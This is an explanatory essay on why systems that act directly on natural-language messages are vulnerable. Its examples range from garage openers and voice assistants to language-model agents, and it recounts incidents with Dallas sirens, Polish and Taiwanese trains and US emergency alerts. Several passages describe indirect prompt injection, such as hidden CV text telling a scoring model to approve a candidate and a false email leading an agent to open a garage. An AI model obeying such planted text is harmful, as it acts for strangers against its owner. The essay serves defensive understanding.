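# Security risks when natural language directly triggers a machine's actions

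## How do words become actions in a machine?

Many machines act on messages. A garage door opens when its motor receives a radio signal, and a smart speaker turns off the lamps when someone in the room asks. More recently, software companies have connected language models, the programs behind chatbots, to email accounts, payment systems and household equipment. A model connected in this way is called an agent, and a sentence typed to it can trigger a bank transfer.

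In all these systems, a message triggers a primitive, which is a basic action that the system can carry out directly, such as unlocking a door, sending a payment or running a program. Actuation is the carrying out of a primitive, including its effect on the world, data or money. The system's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The security problem arises because other people can usually get messages through to the system too. Radio signals travel beyond the property, sound comes in through open windows, and anyone who has an email address can write to it. When a message only gives advice, someone considers it before anything happens. A command takes effect without that review, so what a stranger can do with one depends on the checks that the designers placed between its arrival and actuation.

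The request "open the garage door" is a convenient one to follow, because machines of very different design can carry it out.

### A receiver that reacts to a signal

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain Universal Transmitters for Garage Door Openers* (2004), a ruling in a dispute between makers of remote controls, describes how an ordinary opener works. The user presses a button on a transmitter, which sends a radio signal to a receiver in the garage. The receiver relays the signal to a processing unit, which directs the motor to open or close the door. The process involves no language, and the transmitter has only one command to send, which means "open" or "close" depending on the door's position at the time.

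Early garage remotes were not matched to a particular house, so a driver coming home could open the neighbour's garage as well. Manufacturers then gave each transmitter a code that links it to its own opener. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, fixed codes date from 1984 and rolling codes from 1996. A rolling code changes with every press, so a recording of an earlier press should no longer open the door.

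The receiver checks only the code. Its designers assumed that only the owner's transmitter would produce that code, and that anyone holding the transmitter may open the door at any hour, so a borrowed remote also works. Replacing the radio code with a keyword doesn't change this structure. For example, someone might heat a holiday cottage by texting it an agreed word. Unless the receiver also checks the sender's number, anyone who knows the word can turn on the heating.

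### A voice assistant

A voice assistant accepts speech, which needs several more steps. For Home Assistant, an open-source system for running a smart home, *Assist pipelines* lists the steps in order as wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and, for the spoken reply, text to speech.

The wake word is the name or phrase that opens an exchange. In one arrangement that Home Assistant describes, a small device in the room detects a voice and sends audio to the central software, which checks the audio for the wake word before handling the command that follows. This check establishes that somebody said the word but does not identify the speaker.

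Speech recognition then turns the sound into the text "open the garage door". This text is the recogniser's best estimate, but the later steps process it as if a person in the room had said those exact words to the device.

Next, software matches the text to an intent, a stored description of something the system can do. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* lists sentences that users can try, such as "close the garage door" and "open the main door", with the instruction to use device names exactly as they set them up. Matching considerably limits what a sentence can do, because programmers defined the possible actions beforehand and a sentence that fits none of them moves no equipment.

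In Home Assistant, one part of the software processes the text and another carries out the intent and returns a response. This second part is the natural place to check the action itself, and two checks are in common use. The first is that the owner must choose which devices voice commands can reach. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that, without this choice, a voice command could inadvertently operate a lock or a garage door. The second is a spoken PIN. A forum thread, *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, quotes Home Assistant's documentation for use with Google's assistant, which says that a lock or garage door will not open by voice until the owner has set a PIN, and that the speaker must then say it. Closing and locking need no PIN, which is reasonable because a stranger can usually do less harm by closing a garage door than by opening it.

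Where the owner has set no such safeguard, the machine simply carries out the request. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) use the same example in *Light Commands*, a study of products built on the assistants of Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. The user says "open the garage door" and the door opens at once, with no further interaction. They also note that systems without voice authentication treat anyone nearby as a legitimate user and rely on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep everyone else out of earshot.

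### A language-model agent

A language model takes a sequence of text, cut into fragments called tokens, and predicts the next token. It repeats this until it has produced a reply. The model can't act by itself, so an agent's developers surround it with ordinary software that supplies the text and acts on some of its output.

That software first gathers text into what developers call the context, which includes the developer's instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, and the owner's request. The model then continues the text. If the owner asked to open the garage door, the continuation may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The call might name the tool for opening doors and give "garage" as the argument. A dispatcher, which is conventional code and not part of the model, runs the call. The result goes back into the context and the model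 continues, perhaps with another call. Sample code from Home Assistant allows up to ten rounds for a single request.

A model is more flexible than stored intents. If an owner says "I'm two minutes away and my hands are full", the model may well produce the call that opens the garage, though nobody wrote that sentence down in advance. The drawback is that only the list of tools is fixed, and no list of sentences limits what people can say to trigger the equipment.

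The dispatcher still performs some checks. It validates the arguments against a schema, which lists the arguments a tool takes and their types. Home Assistant's built-in interface for models can reach only the devices that its ordinary voice assistant can reach, and it offers no administrative tasks. Developers can also label a tool as read-only or as able to change or remove something. A tool without labels is treated as the least safe case, one that is destructive and reaches outside the home. However, the labels are meant to help the model decide when to call a tool, so they do not restrict what it can call.

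The dispatcher treats the call as an expression of the owner's wishes. But a correct call to open the garage looks the same whichever sentence in the context led to it, and the owner may not have written all the sentences. Suppose the owner asks the agent to go through the morning's email and open the garage if a parcel is due. The agent calls its email tool, and the software adds the messages to the context, where they and the owner's request form part of the same sequence of tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the inbox as both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of text from strangers.

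Older systems had a similar problem, which could be fixed by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces many computer security flaws to mixing the two. The telephone network used to send its control signals down the same line as callers' voices, so the right sound could operate the switch. A new signalling standard, adopted in the 1980s, moved control to a separate channel, and sounds made into a phone could no longer operate the switch. In databases, a programmer can fix the instruction first and pass the user's text separately, as a parameter, so that the database engine never runs that text as an instruction.

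A language model has no second channel of this kind. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around an email to show that it is data, and they can train a model to prioritize instructions outside the markers. But the markers are tokens too, and the training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email but does not make this impossible. The email must be able to influence the output, because otherwise the agent could not find out from it whether a parcel is due.

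### Authentication, authorization and validation

People often confuse three kinds of check that can stand between a message and its effect. A household example can show how they differ. Ines owns a house with a controller that has three primitives, which switch the lights, set the boiler's target temperature, and unlock the front door. Marek cleans the house on Tuesdays. Ines has registered his phone with the controller and set rules for it. Marek may switch the lights at any time and unlock the front door on Tuesdays between nine and noon, but he may not change the boiler setting.

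Authentication means establishing who sent a message. The controller does this by checking a secret key stored on each registered phone. This identifies the phone, not the person, so anyone who finds Marek's phone unlocked can pass as Marek. Authorization means deciding whether that sender may cause this action, with these arguments, now. Validation means checking that the requested action is well formed and acceptable in the system's current state, regardless of who requested it. For example, the boiler accepts only targets between 5 and 25 degrees, and the lock will not extend its bolt while the door is open.

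At eight on a Wednesday evening, Marek's phone sends a request to unlock the front door. The key is right, so the request passes authentication. It names a real lock, the door is closed and the mechanism is working, so it also passes validation. It fails authorization because Marek's permission covers only Tuesday morning. A controller with only the first two checks would have opened the door.

| Request | Authentication | Authorization | Validation |
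|---|---|---|---|
| Marek's phone, Wednesday evening: unlock the front door | Passes | Fails: Tuesday mornings only | Passes |
| Ines's phone: set the boiler to 60 degrees | Passes | Passes | Fails: above the limit |
| Unknown number, signed "Ines": turn on the hall light | Fails | No basis for a decision | Passes |

The request from the unknown number shows why authorization depends on authentication, because a controller cannot apply rules about who may do what until it has identified the sender. Authentication does not depend on authorization. Surapani and colleagues call authentication necessary but insufficient, since identifying the agent that sent a request does not establish whether it may perform that action for that person.

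Validation is the most familiar of the three in physical equipment, because it protects against accidents as well as intruders. US law requires it for garage doors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR § 1211.8* (2014) provides for a light-beam sensor, or an equivalent device, that reverses a closing door when something is in the way and prevents an open door from closing. The opener must also confirm, at least once in each closing cycle, that the sensor is present and working. *Expert Perspectives*, from ULSE, the organisation behind the relevant safety standard, adds that an opener needs both a built-in reversal system and either an electric eye or an edge sensor. These protections work the same way whoever presses the button, so they keep the owner from closing the door on a child but do not stop a burglar with a copied remote from opening it.

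The three designs combine the checks differently. A coded opener authenticates a transmitter and treats possession of it as permission. A voice assistant with a list of exposed devices has a rough form of capability gating, which limits the primitives anyone can use through it, but it often cannot identify the speaker. In an agent, the schema handles part of validation. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes" and other software has to decide whether the call may run. They reject treating the model's decision to make a call as authorization, which is a tempting shortcut. Checking each call in this way, with its actual arguments, is called per-call authorization.

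### The confused deputy

A system can check authorization and still go wrong if it checks the authority of the wrong party. The standard account is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy had worked with the computers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared machines. His account concerns a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run.

Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, in a file in the system directory where it was stored. To let it write them, Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had come across the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed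 the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them inadequate. The compiler could refuse any file in the system directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff granted the licence.

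Hardy attributes the problem to a compiler that "serves two masters". It had authority from both the customer who ran it and its licence, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a customer without a capability for the billing records could not make the compiler write to them.

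In terms of the example of Ines's household, the customer was a known user and the file name was well formed. The operating system also checked whether the write was permitted, but it checked the compiler's permissions, even though the request had come from the customer.

An agent is a deputy of this sort. It has its owner's authority over the inbox and the front door, but it also reads text from people who have no such authority. Prompt injection, a term coined in 2022, exploits this position by placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model acts on them. The injection is direct when the attacker writes into the prompt, as a visitor typing to a shop's chatbot can. It is indirect when a third party without access to the conversation plants the instructions in something the agent will fetch. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt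 Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and tool output as places where this can happen. David C gives the example of a job candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it.

The flaw in Hardy's compiler is easier to repair than the one in a language model. The compiler always distinguished the customer's file name from the one its programmers had built in, and lacked only a way to attach the right authority to each. A model does not reliably separate its owner's words from a stranger's, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects no complete fix. He advises focusing on conventional safeguards outside the model that limit what it can set in motion, and not using models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

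## When does advice turn into a command?

Hardy's compiler and an email agent both act on text without weighing it against anything else. Computer scientists have also built programs that combine advice with information they already have before acting. In these programs, that information can outweigh a bad message, and we can see exactly what a designer would have to remove for the message to always determine the action.

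### Programs built to take advice

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the "advice taker", a program that had not yet been built. At the time, programmers instructed computers mainly in imperative sentences, each ordering a step. McCarthy wanted to instruct the machine as people instruct each other, mostly in declarative sentences that describe the situation, plus a few that say what is wanted. In the paper's example, the program is given the premises that its user is at a desk at home, that the car is also at home, that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that the user wants to be at the airport. From these premises the program deduces an imperative, to walk from the desk to the car, and it obeys any imperative it deduces.

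McCarthy put off learning from experience until a later version, so the planned program could not use experience to override a false statement. When the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that a machine should not routinely reason from false premises, McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless, although its premises "cannot be guaranteed". If someone told the program that the car was at home when it was at the mechanic's, the program would still send its user out to the driveway to get it.

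The airport example also shows that a message can trigger an action without containing a command. In the earlier garage example, the owner asks an agent to open the door if a parcel is due. A false email about a parcel would lead the agent to open it, and a filter would find no instruction in the email.

Later designs also let experience shape a program's behavior through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch such a learner and make suggestions at any time, written in a simple programming language. Their method inserted each suggestion into the neural network that the learner used to estimate how good each action was, where later rewards could adjust it like anything else the program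 had learned.

Nandivada's lecture slides *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (2000) summarise tests of a 1994 version of the learner in a video game with enemies and obstacles. One piece of advice was to move east and then north when an enemy was near to the west and an obstacle was near to the north. The learner's average total reward was 1.32 without advice and between 1.72 and 2.01 with one of four pieces of advice. All four were sensible, so the scores show that good advice helps, but not how quickly the learner drops bad advice, which Nandivada says later learning will "wash out". *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) cites Maclin's doctoral thesis for the claim that an agent recovers from poor advice reasonably quickly.

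In Kuhlmann and colleagues' simulated soccer task, three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two opponents in a 20-metre square, and the keeper with the ball either holds it or passes. The learner gives each action a value, which is an estimate of how long the keepers will retain possession after it. A separate advice unit checks whether a piece of advice applies at that moment. If it does, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action the advice recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from the value of an action the advice discourages. The keeper normally takes the action with the highest total.

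Suppose a keeper has learned to value passing at 12 and holding the ball at 9. Advice to hold adds a bonus of 2, which raises holding to 11, so the keeper still passes. If the two values were closer, the keeper would follow the advice at first. But it keeps learning, and if holding turns out badly, it can lower its own estimate of holding until the bonus no longer changes its choice. Kuhlmann and colleagues call this "unlearning" the advice. In their tests, advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within eight metres consistently improved play, while advice against passing along the edge did not. Two pieces of advice together usually helped less than either alone, possibly because they cancelled out when they conflicted.

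The project aimed to use advice in ordinary English, but the researchers tested the English parser separately. The parser, which translated English into a formal coaching language, got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the others mostly right. The researchers wrote the advice for the soccer tests in the formal language, so no test ran from an English sentence to a change in play.

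These learners correct for bad advice by following it and getting poor results. This works in a game that restarts thousands of times, but it works much less well when the machine can transfer money or open a front door, because the sender may only need it to follow bad advice once.

### How much should one message count?

The soccer learner's bonus is 2.0 however reliable the adviser is. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, put reliability into the calculation. In their method a person watches an agent and marks its actions "right" or "wrong". For each action in a given situation, D is the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones. C is the assumed reliability of the adviser, meaning the probability that a mark agrees with the best course of action. If only one action is best, the marks support action a in proportion to

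C^(D_a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D_j over all other actions j)

The agent also has its own policy, which gives the probability, based on its experience, that each action is the best one. The agent multiplies the two figures for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021), by other researchers, uses the same rule but replaces the numerical marks with advice in natural language.

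Such an agent might control Ines's front door, with two actions, "unlock" and "leave locked". On an ordinary evening, its policy gives "unlock" a probability of 5% and "leave locked" 95%. It then receives one message in favor of unlocking, so D is 1 for "unlock" and 0 for "leave locked". The formula multiplies the probability of unlocking by C and the probability of leaving the door locked by 1 − C. If C is 0.8, the products are 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Dividing 0.04 by their sum, 0.23, gives unlocking a new probability of about 17%.

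| Assumed reliability (C) | One approval multiplies the odds of unlocking by | Probability of unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 84% |
| 1 | No finite number | 100% |

When C is 0.5, the adviser is no better than a coin toss and the message changes nothing. When C is 1, the agent's own policy no longer matters, and the message would have opened the door even if the agent's initial probability of opening it had been one in a million instead of 5%. A command is therefore advice from a source that the receiver treats as infallible. Griffith and colleagues require C to be strictly between 0 and 1, so the last row is the limit of their rule.

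Lowering C does not make the door safe, because an agent that picks its actions according to these probabilities would still unlock it about one time in six at C = 0.8. The rule also counts messages rather than senders, so four approvals at that setting raise the probability of unlocking to about 93%, even if one person sent all four.

C also covers only one source of error. Griffith and colleagues assume that the adviser knows the right answer and that noise in the channel garbles some of the marks. But a burglar's message can arrive intact and still be wrong to act on. If the agent knew that a message came from a burglar, it could use a C below 0.5 and count the approval as a reason to keep the door locked, but the formula doesn't identify the sender.

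Experiments by Griffith and colleagues show why designers are tempted to set C high anyway. The experiments used a simulated adviser in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In one test, the adviser commented on half of the agent's actions and was right 80% of the time. The agent learned faster when it assumed a reliability of 1 than when it assumed the correct 0.8, and at 0.55 it learned about as slowly as it did with no advice. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy in general, especially when feedback is rare. In these games, however, the adviser was honest and the agent could lose only points by making a mistake.

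### Four design changes that remove the weighing

Designers of smart locks and email agents make four changes that have the same effect as setting C = 1, although nobody writes that in the code. Each change has a good practical reason.

Automatic parsing can help turn advice into a command. Maclin and Shavlik's adviser had to write a small program, which kept out almost everyone. Software that turns ordinary speech or text directly into an action lets anyone be the adviser, and nobody has to read the message first. Misunderstandings also become more harmful. A parser as unreliable as the one in the soccer project does little harm when its output shifts a value by 2.0, but a lock that acts on the same output may open because of a mistranslation.

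Standing credentials can also turn advice into a command. An owner connects an agent to a bank account once, and the agent keeps the access. A later message needs no authority of its own, because the agent supplies it, as the compiler's licence did at Tymshare. The owner's single decision to connect the account takes the place of a decision about each later payment. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), a study from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, describes a scheme that limits this problem by giving credentials a lifetime. A chain of credentials expires as soon as its shortest-lived link does, and the system must then obtain fresh ones.

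A machine that always listens through an inbox, microphone or radio receiver also lets strangers send it messages at any time, including when its owner is asleep or away. In the advice-taking experiments, by contrast, the researchers chose the adviser and decided when advice could arrive.

The last change is that no person or policy can stop the message from taking effect. Lampson and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in computer security, in which a "reference monitor" guards each file or device and authorizes or refuses every request. A person who reads a proposed payment before approving it does a similar job less consistently. Many automated systems have neither a monitor nor a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company wants its model Claude to behave, says that some businesses run Claude in automated pipelines with no human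 user.

Any of these changes can be harmless by itself. Dictation software parses speech automatically, but the writer sees the words before sending them. A nightly backup runs on standing credentials but takes no messages from outside. Combining the changes is dangerous because a stranger's message can then directly trigger an action that only the owner should be able to order. Outdoor sirens and voice assistants have both acted on strangers' signals in this way.

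### Obedience to a person and obedience to a channel

An obvious objection is that people want machines to obey. Someone who asks for the hall light does not want the controller to weigh the request against past data first. McCarthy himself listed speed as an advantage of imperatives, because the procedure is already laid out. And an agent that had only a 17% chance of following Ines's own request to unlock the door would leave her locked out five times out of six. On this view, weighing advice suits a learner that knows little about soccer but is a fault in a lock.

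The objection is right about Ines. If she has the authority to open her own door and the system has established that the request is hers, there is little reason to weigh her wishes against the controller's usual behavior. But a controller never receives a request from Ines directly. As Lampson and colleagues point out, everything a person tells a computer arrives over some channel, such as a keyboard, a wire or a network connection. They say that a channel "speaks for" a person if a message on it is good enough reason to conclude that the person said it. The system has to establish that a channel speaks for Ines before it can treat a message on that channel as her request.

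A channel's overall record can be a poor guide to whether a particular request is authorized. Suppose that 99 of every 100 messages on a household's voice channel come from the family. Setting the channel's trust level, C, to 0.99 is probably reasonable for requests about the lights. But strangers do not send a random sample of messages. They may send hardly any of the requests about the lights and most of the requests to unlock the door at three in the morning. With a single value of C for the whole channel, the system would trust both kinds of request equally.

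This still lets the machine obey many commands. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker form of "speaks for" that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a file. Similarly, any voice in the hall could speak for the household about the lights, while only Ines's registered phone could speak for her about the lock. Guests could then use the lamps without enrolling, and the owner would lose little if a stranger used them too.

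Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude. Its principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and those products' users. Claude should generally follow a business's instructions even without a stated reason, much as an employee would, unless they involve serious harm. But it should treat instructions in emails, documents, search results and tool outputs as information, which may affect what it does for its principals but which it need not obey. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic.

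Anthropic lets Claude be less wary of a message from a doubtful sender when the message asks it to be more cautious. For example, Claude can follow a request not to swear even if the origin of the request is uncertain, because it would do the same for an ordinary user. Similarly, a voice assistant may require a PIN to unlock a door but not to lock it. This reasoning works less well for equipment whose cautious action causes disruption, such as a train that a stranger can stop by radio.

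The constitution guides how Anthropic trains Claude but does not change the software around it, so a dispatcher with no policy of its own will still run any call Claude makes by mistake.

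## What happened when equipment obeyed a signal from anyone?

Emergency equipment is a clear example of how a message can work as a command, because its designers wanted it to react at once. Between 2013 and 2026, people with no authority to raise an alarm set off a city's sirens, stopped trains in two countries, and put false warnings on American radio and television. The missing check differed from case to case, so a repair that would have prevented one incident would not have prevented another.

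### Sirens in Dallas and trains in Poland

Dallas uses 156 outdoor sirens to warn residents to take shelter from dangerous weather. On the night of 7 April 2017, all of them sounded, though there was no tornado. *Not so silent night* (Stengle, 2017) reports that they started at 11:42 p.m. and went through about 15 cycles of 90 seconds. They stopped at 1:17 a.m., when officials shut down the whole system.

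Much of the harm was to the emergency telephone line, which received about 4,400 calls between roughly 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., twice as many as it usually gets from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. About 800 of them came between midnight and 12:15 a.m., and the longest wait was six minutes. The shutdown also left Dallas without sirens while technicians looked for a safe way to restart them, although other alert services still worked.

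Dallas officials would not describe the attack on the city's sirens. StateScoop's *Tornado sirens in Dallas suburbs deactivated after being hacked and set off* attributes it to someone who transmitted a signal to the radio system that controls them. This suggests that the equipment checked the form of the signal but did not authenticate the sender. Later, sirens woke residents of two Dallas suburbs, DeSoto and Lancaster, at about 2:30 one morning. The suburbs' shared network ran on similar technology, and officials there also switched it off.

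Polish trains had the same weakness because their radio system had no encryption or authentication. A "radio-stop" is an emergency signal that stops a locomotive when its radio receives it. In August 2023 somebody broadcast one near the city of Szczecin. Paganini (2023), in *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, cites media reports that at least 20 trains stopped and that the disruption lasted for hours. The security expert Lukasz Olejnik told *Wired* that descriptions of the signal had been public for years and that a teenager could have sent it.

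The lack of authentication also made it hard to work out who was responsible, because anyone could have sent the signal. Stanisław Zaryn, a Polish security official, spoke of Russian and Belarusian attempts to destabilise the country, but said that investigators were ruling nothing out.

Szczecin was not an isolated case. Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined how the railways had handled crises from 2020 to 2023. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* lists unauthorised radio-stop signals during those years among the problems that prompted questions, but gives no count of them and no separate finding. The auditors mainly criticised the infrastructure minister, whose crisis plan identified risks for road transport but none for rail. They rated the railway companies' own procedures more highly. Such procedures can help a railway recover from a false stop, but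 they don't prevent locomotives from braking at the next false signal.

### Did a computer or a driver stop the Taiwanese trains?

At 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, Taiwan High Speed Rail's control centre received an emergency alarm that appeared to come from a maintenance department handheld radio. Prosecutors have charged a 23-year-old student with sending it. They allege that a friend supplied a radio and the network's settings, and that the student used them to pose as a legitimate user, out of curiosity about radio technology (張, 2026, *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*). No court had ruled on the charges at that point. The student first said he had pressed the button by accident with the radio in his pocket, an explanation that heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* calls unconvincing.

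Reports differ on how many trains stopped. *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail* (Shan, 2026) cites a company statement that mentions three operating trains, while *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives four. The indictment lists three trains in passenger service and one running empty, which accounts for the difference.

According to the indictment, the four trains were delayed by a total of 48 minutes, an average of 12 minutes each. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* gives that total as the length of a disruption to the entire network. Shan reports that normal service resumed 20 minutes after the alarm, when inspections were complete.

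The accounts of the braking are also compatible. A computer at the control centre automatically forwarded the alarm to drivers near its source, who then applied the emergency brakes by hand. Paganini (2026), in *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack*, explains that the railway treats this alarm as a possible matter of life and death, and that trains in the affected zone must make a manual emergency stop immediately.

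Having a person operate the brake added little security. The drivers received an alarm that looked genuine and had no independent way to check it, and the procedure required them to stop the train without waiting, so the alarm was effectively a command. When software asks a person to confirm an action, that person can be in the same position if they have no way to judge the action.

A person adds a check only if they have information that the sender does not control and are free to act on it. The control centre's staff had such information but used it only after the trains had stopped. They first contacted the sender of the alarm, who gave contradictory answers and then broke off. This was a weak test because it worked only if the impostor answered badly. The staff then confirmed that all the company's handheld radios were in place, which was much better evidence because the sender could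 not influence the result. Doing this before braking would have been risky, however, because a train at 300 kilometres an hour travels 2.5 kilometres during a 30-second call.

Unlike the Polish system, Taiwan's network had some authentication. The Next Web reports that it had seven layers of verification, but that its cryptographic keys had not changed in the 19 years since the line opened. A radio with copied settings apparently passed every layer. Because the keys never expired, anyone who obtained them could use them indefinitely. The credentials with limited lifetimes that Lampson and colleagues described in 1992 would have made old settings useless, though they would not have stopped someone with newly leaked ones.

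### A real alert, three years late

In the United States, broadcasters pass on official warnings through the Emergency Alert System. *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the communications regulator, the FCC, describes two ways a station can receive an alert, over the internet or from another station's broadcast. Broadcast alerts contain audio codes that give the type of emergency, the area and when the alert expires. The receiving station's equipment uses these codes to determine whether to transmit the alert to its own audience. Other stations may then pick up that transmission, forming what the FCC calls a "daisy chain".

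In October 2014 a radio programme set off the chain by mistake. The host of *The Bobby Bones Show* was commenting on an alert test that had interrupted a World Series baseball game, and the segment included a recording of the first nationwide test, from 9 November 2011. That recording contained the code for a national emergency message from the President, which stations' equipment is designed to relay automatically, interrupting whatever is on. The show aired on more than 70 affiliated stations, according to the FCC.

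The code also contained the date of the original test. But the FCC's *iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015) explains that some receivers did not have a "strict time" setting switched on and did not detect that the date was wrong. They treated the recording as a live alert and relayed it to other stations, which set off false alerts in several states. A relay like this, or a software agent that starts work whenever someone posts a comment, can spread the effect of one message far beyond the people who first received it.

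Security engineers call the reuse of an old message a replay. Nobody forged the alert, and authentication alone would not have stopped it, because a signature on the 2011 test would still have been valid in 2014. The receivers also needed a freshness check to confirm that the message was current. Garage remotes use rolling codes for this. A broadcast alert can use a date and an expiry time if the receiver checks them against an accurate clock.

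The show's owner, iHeart, paid a $1 million penalty. It also agreed to turn on strict time checking in all its alert equipment by August 2015 and to make its best efforts to remove recorded alert tones from its playback systems. The settlement bound only iHeart, although other companies' receivers had also relayed the alert.

### Forged signals and hijacked transmitters

In Dallas, Szczecin and Taiwan, the sender apparently used separate equipment to imitate an authorised source. An attacker can also take over the authorised equipment and make it send a false message. In 2013, television viewers in several states received an emergency alert that the dead were rising from their graves. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, attributes the alert to attackers who got into alerting equipment protected by default passwords.

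In November 2025, the FCC warned of a newer series of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* reports that attackers had gained access to poorly secured equipment that carries programmes from studios to remote transmitters. Stations in Texas and Virginia broadcast false alert tones and obscene language, and some learned of it only when listeners complained. The FCC urged stations to install security updates, replace default passwords, put the equipment behind firewalls and check its logs for intruders.

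These measures protect a station from hijacking but do nothing about a forger with a separate transmitter. The defences against the three kinds of false message overlap very little:

| False message | Receiver checks the sender | Receiver checks the date | Station secures its equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | Blocks it, if the keys are secret | Little help, since a forger can supply a current date | No help |
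| Replayed | Not enough alone | Blocks it, if the clock is right | No help if the station itself plays the recording |
| Hijacked | Can stop other stations relaying it, unless the attacker can also sign | Little help | The main defence |

Even a perfect check at the receiving stations would not have kept the audiences in Texas and Virginia from hearing the tones, which came directly from the station they had tuned in to.

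### Why designers left emergency signals open

Some of this was carelessness, such as leaving default passwords unchanged, but there is a good argument for letting many people raise an alarm and for obeying it without question. A track worker may find a broken rail, or a driver may see a car on the neighbouring line. The approaching train needs to stop even if the nearest working radio belongs to another company or has an expired key.

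The argument can be put as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, M the cost of ignoring a genuine alarm, and F the cost of stopping for a false one. Stopping is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If ignoring a genuine alarm is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping for a false one, a driver should brake whenever the probability that an alarm is genuine is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The driver should therefore obey the next alarm even on a line where nearly every alarm is a hoax. This makes the rule easy to exploit, because a forger can count on the same response each time.

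By this comparison, a new check that wrongly blocks one genuine alarm has to prevent 1,000 false stops to make up for it. The ratio is only an illustration, and F may be larger than it looks. Hard braking can injure passengers, and people who have heard several false alarms may respond slowly to a real one, a concern the FCC raised in the iHeart case when it warned of "Cry Wolf" use of the tones. The balance is different for sirens because a false alarm can itself delay help, as the queue of emergency calls in Dallas showed.

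Not every alarm has to stay open to everyone. A check that identifies the sender lets a system treat known and unknown senders differently. For example, a railway could stop trains when an unknown radio sends the signal, but alert the control centre that the source is unverified so that staff begin checking at once. This would not prevent the first false stop, but it could shorten the delay and make a second false stop less likely.

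### What operators changed, and what it costs

Authentication is easiest to add where one organisation issues all the radios. *高鐵無線電遭盜接 鐵道局揪3缺失* (李, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Railway Bureau inspected the high-speed rail operator and faulted its monitoring, management of identifiers and custody of devices. The company has since updated the identifiers and added encrypted identity verification, according to 三立新聞網's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵*. It can also now detect a radio that registers from an unexpected place, which could expose a copied radio even when its settings are correct. Other Taiwanese rail and metro operators have had to review their own systems.

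StateScoop reports that San Francisco, which also controls its sirens by radio, upgraded their encryption. In 2023, Poland's transport agency was planning to upgrade the railway's systems by 2025, so the open signal would remain in use until the upgrade.

The American alert system is harder to change, because thousands of separate organisations send and relay its messages. The FCC dealt with hijacking first. Its new rule took effect on 29 September 2026 (FCC, 2026) and makes much of the earlier advice mandatory. Broadcasters and other participants must replace default passwords, install security updates promptly, and use a firewall or similar barrier to restrict remote access. The FCC estimates that this will cost some 25,800 providers about $26 million in total, or roughly $1,000 each, and considers that an overestimate. It dropped a broader 2022 proposal for full security plans, which small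 stations had said they could not afford.

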